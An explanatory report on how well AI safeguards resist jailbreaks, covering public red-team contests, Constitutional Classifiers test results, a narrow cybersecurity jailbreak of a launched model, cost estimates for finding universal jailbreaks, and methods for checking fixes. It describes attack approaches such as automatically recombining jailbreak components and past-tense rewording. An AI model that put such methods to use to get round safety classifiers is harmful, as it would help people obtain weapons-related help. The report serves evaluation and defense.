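There is little evidence so far that more capable models recognize attacks better. UK AISI and Gray Swan ran a contest in spring 2025 in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times (Gray Swan, 2025). When UK AISI compared models' robustness to attacks from the contest with their scores on a science benchmark, these scores accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret requests that its weaker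 monitor can't.

### Why guard the gravest harms first

Developers have good reasons for protecting some categories more than others. They have a limited number of researchers, and help with a biological weapon could contribute to a catastrophe, unlike help with a rude message. UK AISI adds that a category with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, because blocking it inconveniences ordinary users less.

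False positives strengthen the argument. Suppose a developer builds a separate classifier for each of 20 categories, and each wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of traffic. If the errors don't overlap, together they would wrongly block 1 percent of all requests. A classifier for a category such as fraud would probably have a higher error rate, because many ordinary requests about banking and passwords resemble harmful ones.

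Broad blocking can seriously obstruct legitimate work, even in a category as grave as biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a weapon. But legitimate medical research often involves dangerous material. For example, scientists developed a blood pressure drug from toxic components of snake venom. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the list of rules behind the classifier and retrained it, which cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. The system still blocked professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Few users would accept blocking as broad as at launch in every category.

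UK AISI also argues that a defense that eventually fails can still be useful. The cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall quickly, so safeguards on today's best models can't keep a dangerous ability out of reach forever. But they can delay its spread, which gives governments and others time to prepare. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer".

The case for starting with the gravest harms has limits. A harm can be serious without being in the best-defended category, as GAO's explosives and grid plans were. Less dramatic harms can also do more damage in total if they are common enough. The buffer also ends when any capable model becomes easy to misuse, so one company's strong safeguards may only send an attacker to a competitor. These are good reasons for a company to widen its protection over time, but they don't make it unreasonable to start with the gravest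 harms, as long as the company doesn't present a narrow defense as a general one.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their stated scope

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a clear example of a narrow defense. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues wrote a harm policy, or "constitution", listing forbidden and permitted content, and used it to generate synthetic data for training two classifiers. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the model's answer as the model wrote it. The tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

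In 2025, Anthropic offered prizes to the public for breaking the system. One participant found a universal jailbreak, and the company paid out $55,000, according to the online summary *constitutional classifiers*. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the defense also increased computing by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Its main classifier reads each answer together with the request, which closes a gap that testers had found in the older design. To save computing power, a linear probe on the model's activations first checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about 5.5 percent of traffic, to the larger classifier.

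The researchers tested four designs by paying people to find attacks on them. They gave the participants eight questions and counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to at least six, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Red-team messages | High-risk attacks found | Per 1,000 messages | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
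| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier (final design) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final design has the lowest rate of high-risk attacks and needs only 3.5 percent as much extra computation as the oldest design. But the counts are too small to rank the designs with confidence. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 messages would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks. If attacks turn up at random, there is about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none even if the true rate hasn't changed. The designs also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and prizes partway through the series.

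The new design contributes less to the low refusal rate than it seems to. Cunningham and colleagues compare its rate of 0.05 percent with the original system's 0.38 percent, but the older design refused only 0.073 percent of live traffic with the thresholds used in this study.

The paper's main claim is that nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. This depends on counting an attack as universal only if it got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The single high-risk attack must have got such answers to six or seven. Elsewhere the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain, and this attack seems to meet that definition.

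Even so, the claim is much better than a statement that the system resists jailbreaks, because readers can see what it covers. A narrow claim is sound if it names the harms, the product version, the kind of attacker and the effort spent, and if the test covers that whole scope and includes harmless requests close to the boundary. The developer should also publish some results from outside the scope, even if they are poor, because readers will otherwise tend to assume that the protection extends further than it does.

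A sound claim about a defense can also become outdated when the defense changes. Anthropic's August update moved the boundary of Fable 5's biology classifier, so the many hours testers spent on the launch version are weaker evidence about the new one. The company checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and professional dual-use requests, but that doesn't establish how much protection, if any, it gave up for the 85 percent reduction.

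### Who finds which failures

A bounty that turns up no attack may only show that the people who could have found one didn't take part. In the bounty on the two-stage design without a probe, participants found no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions, but outside experts later used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks of that design.

Experts can also work privately with a developer. The research nonprofit FAR.AI reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and helped OpenAI and Anthropic reduce them. But there are few such experts, and they usually pursue goals agreed on beforehand. Public contests bring in far more people and let organizers compare many models under the same rules, though participants still choose from a fixed list of goals.

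Other outsiders can report failures that nobody had set out to find. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and its own teams test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Amazon researchers then reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government responded by restricting foreigners' access to the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality. Access returned on July 1.

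Both sides of the dispute that followed have some support. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #76*, notes that the safeguards were supposed to block this type of use, so the defense did fail. Anthropic replies that the method gave attackers no unusual ability. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. It also argues that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't force a recall, since every product on the market has such jailbreaks. UK AISI's record makes that plausible, although Anthropic is not a neutral judge because it has just lost access to its customers.

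The earlier tests were not necessarily wrong. They found no universal jailbreak, which does not rule out narrow ones, and the reported jailbreak was narrow. To help developers decide which reports are urgent, Anthropic and several partners propose scoring each jailbreak on how much new ability it gives, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale would be useful, but someone other than the affected developer should check the scores.

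Outside reports still can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many people tried and gave up without telling anyone.

### What it costs to break current models

In July 2026 FAR.AI compared four leading models under the same conditions. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, recombined them automatically, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and other serious threats. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. They estimated what it would cost someone with the same tools to find a universal attack.

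*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack. It estimates that a universal jailbreak for either model would cost at least $14,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to break. Finding an attack on Grok that worked in every domain cost $58, and finding one that worked in the cyber domain alone cost $24.

The low figures are firmer evidence than the high ones. A model that breaks for $58 under a mostly automatic attack is plainly weak, and some of the attack's components were easy to find on public websites. The $14,000 figure is only a lower limit for this method. FAR.AI says that an expert who learns from each result would probably find many more successful attacks, and that for some models this expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The figures also cover the cost of searching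 with FAR.AI's tools but not of building them. These results are consistent with UK AISI's finding that every system eventually breaks, because UK AISI's experts invent new attacks.

Gray Swan's more recent contest, in November, ranked 24 models. Participants made 5.7 million attempts to break the models, and 157,308 of them, or 2.8 percent, succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The overall rate in the 2025 contest was about 3.4 percent, but the drop doesn't mean models have become safer, because the models, the goals and perhaps the participants were different.

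### From 2.8 percent to 51 percent

A rate per attempt can sound reassuring because few people stop after one. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 25 is:

- at 0.3 percent per attempt, 1 − 0.997²⁵, or about 7 percent
- at 2.8 percent, 1 − 0.972²⁵, or about 51 percent
- at 11.4 percent, 1 − 0.886²⁵, or about 95 percent

These are only rough guides, because real attempts are seldom independent. Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt, and several messages in a conversation may belong to the same attack. People also learn from failures, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. Once they find a method that works, they can repeat it, adding many breaks to the total without discovering anything new.

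The contest's figures suggest that successes were heavily concentrated. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If every message had an independent 2.8 percent chance of success and participants had sent similar numbers of messages, practically all of them would have had a break. Only 1,179 of the 4,508, or 26 percent, did, averaging 133 breaks each. Some participants surely sent only a few messages, but skill and repeated use of the same method probably also explain much of the pattern.

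The calculation can overstate the risk when some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose half of the harmful requests succeed 5.6 percent of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 2.8 percent, but the chance of success after 25 tries on a randomly chosen request is 38 percent rather than 51 percent. At the extreme, 2.8 percent of requests might always work and the rest never, in which case trying again wouldn't help. Testers can avoid making assumptions about how success rates vary by reporting the share of goals achieved within a fixed number of attempts.

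### Public tests and an adversarial one

A buyer comparing many products may prefer a single score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index, which combines five tests, on December 1. Four are adapted from public evaluations, and the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, checks whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. The index rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on refusals.

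The public tests are useful for comparing basic behavior, but developers may have trained on them or on similar requests. The adversarial test is harder, and a large gap between public and adversarial scores is informative. Suppose a model scores 95 on each of the four public tests and 40 on the adversarial one. If all five counted equally, its overall score would be 84, the same as a model that scored 84 on every test. Someone worried about deliberate misuse should prefer the second model, so a buyer needs to see the five results separately.

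A good adversarial score is still limited evidence because the test uses common techniques and has no attacker who adapts to each model's replies. Artificial Analysis plans to use more sophisticated techniques in later versions. The score can be compared directly with the public scores only if the adversarial test disguises the same requests.

The index is deliberately narrow in scope, like the Constitutional Classifiers. It covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and leaves out areas where the right answer depends on judgment or context, including manipulation and data privacy. A company that handles medical records would need other tests to check privacy.

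Test conditions also differ between products. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety classifiers. This is realistic for a determined attacker, who would switch the classifiers off, but it may underrate the safety of a business product that combines an open-weight model with a guardrail its customers can't remove.

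### Turning failures into fixes and fresh tests

Once someone reports a failure, the developer normally trains the defense to block it. Anthropic did this for Fable 5 within weeks. Its new classifier blocks the method from the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases, although it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. This result shows that Anthropic fixed the reported problem, but not whether the classifier would stop a different method with the same aim. Similarly, training models to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense left other kinds of wording untested.

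To measure that, a developer has to keep some failures out of training. It should split them by method rather than randomly by message, since 500 messages may all use the same trick. Cunningham and colleagues did something similar with about 7,000 recorded exchanges, using only those from testers whose work had never been in the training data. But they also used this set to choose how to combine two classifiers, so their best result is slightly inflated. Splitting by tester also doesn't fully separate attack methods, because two testers may have found the same one.

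Holding failures back creates an obvious problem, because a responsible company can't leave a dangerous weakness open just to preserve a test. It can usually avoid the conflict by working in stages. Suppose outsiders have reported 40 distinct methods:

1. Staff confirm each one on the current product and repeat it several times, because a method that works only one time in five could seem fixed by chance.
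2. They train a trial version on 30 of the methods and test it on the other 10.
3. They then add those 10 to the training data, test for new false positives, and release the finished version.

If the trial version blocks 99 percent of attempts with the 30 methods but only 30 percent with the other 10, the fix is mostly a list of known attacks. The second figure is very rough because it comes from only 10 methods, but a gap that large would still be a clear warning. If a weakness is already doing damage, the company should release a quick fix at once and run this experiment on less urgent reports.

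After the last step, the 10 methods are no longer a fresh test, but the company can add them to the old threats it retests after every update. The next fresh test has to come from new bounties, contests or outside experts. Gray Swan gets attacks for its private benchmarks from its contests, and FAR.AI held back some attacks when it published its leaderboard. Evaluators who keep attacks private can check whether a developer has fixed the general weakness or only the examples it was shown.
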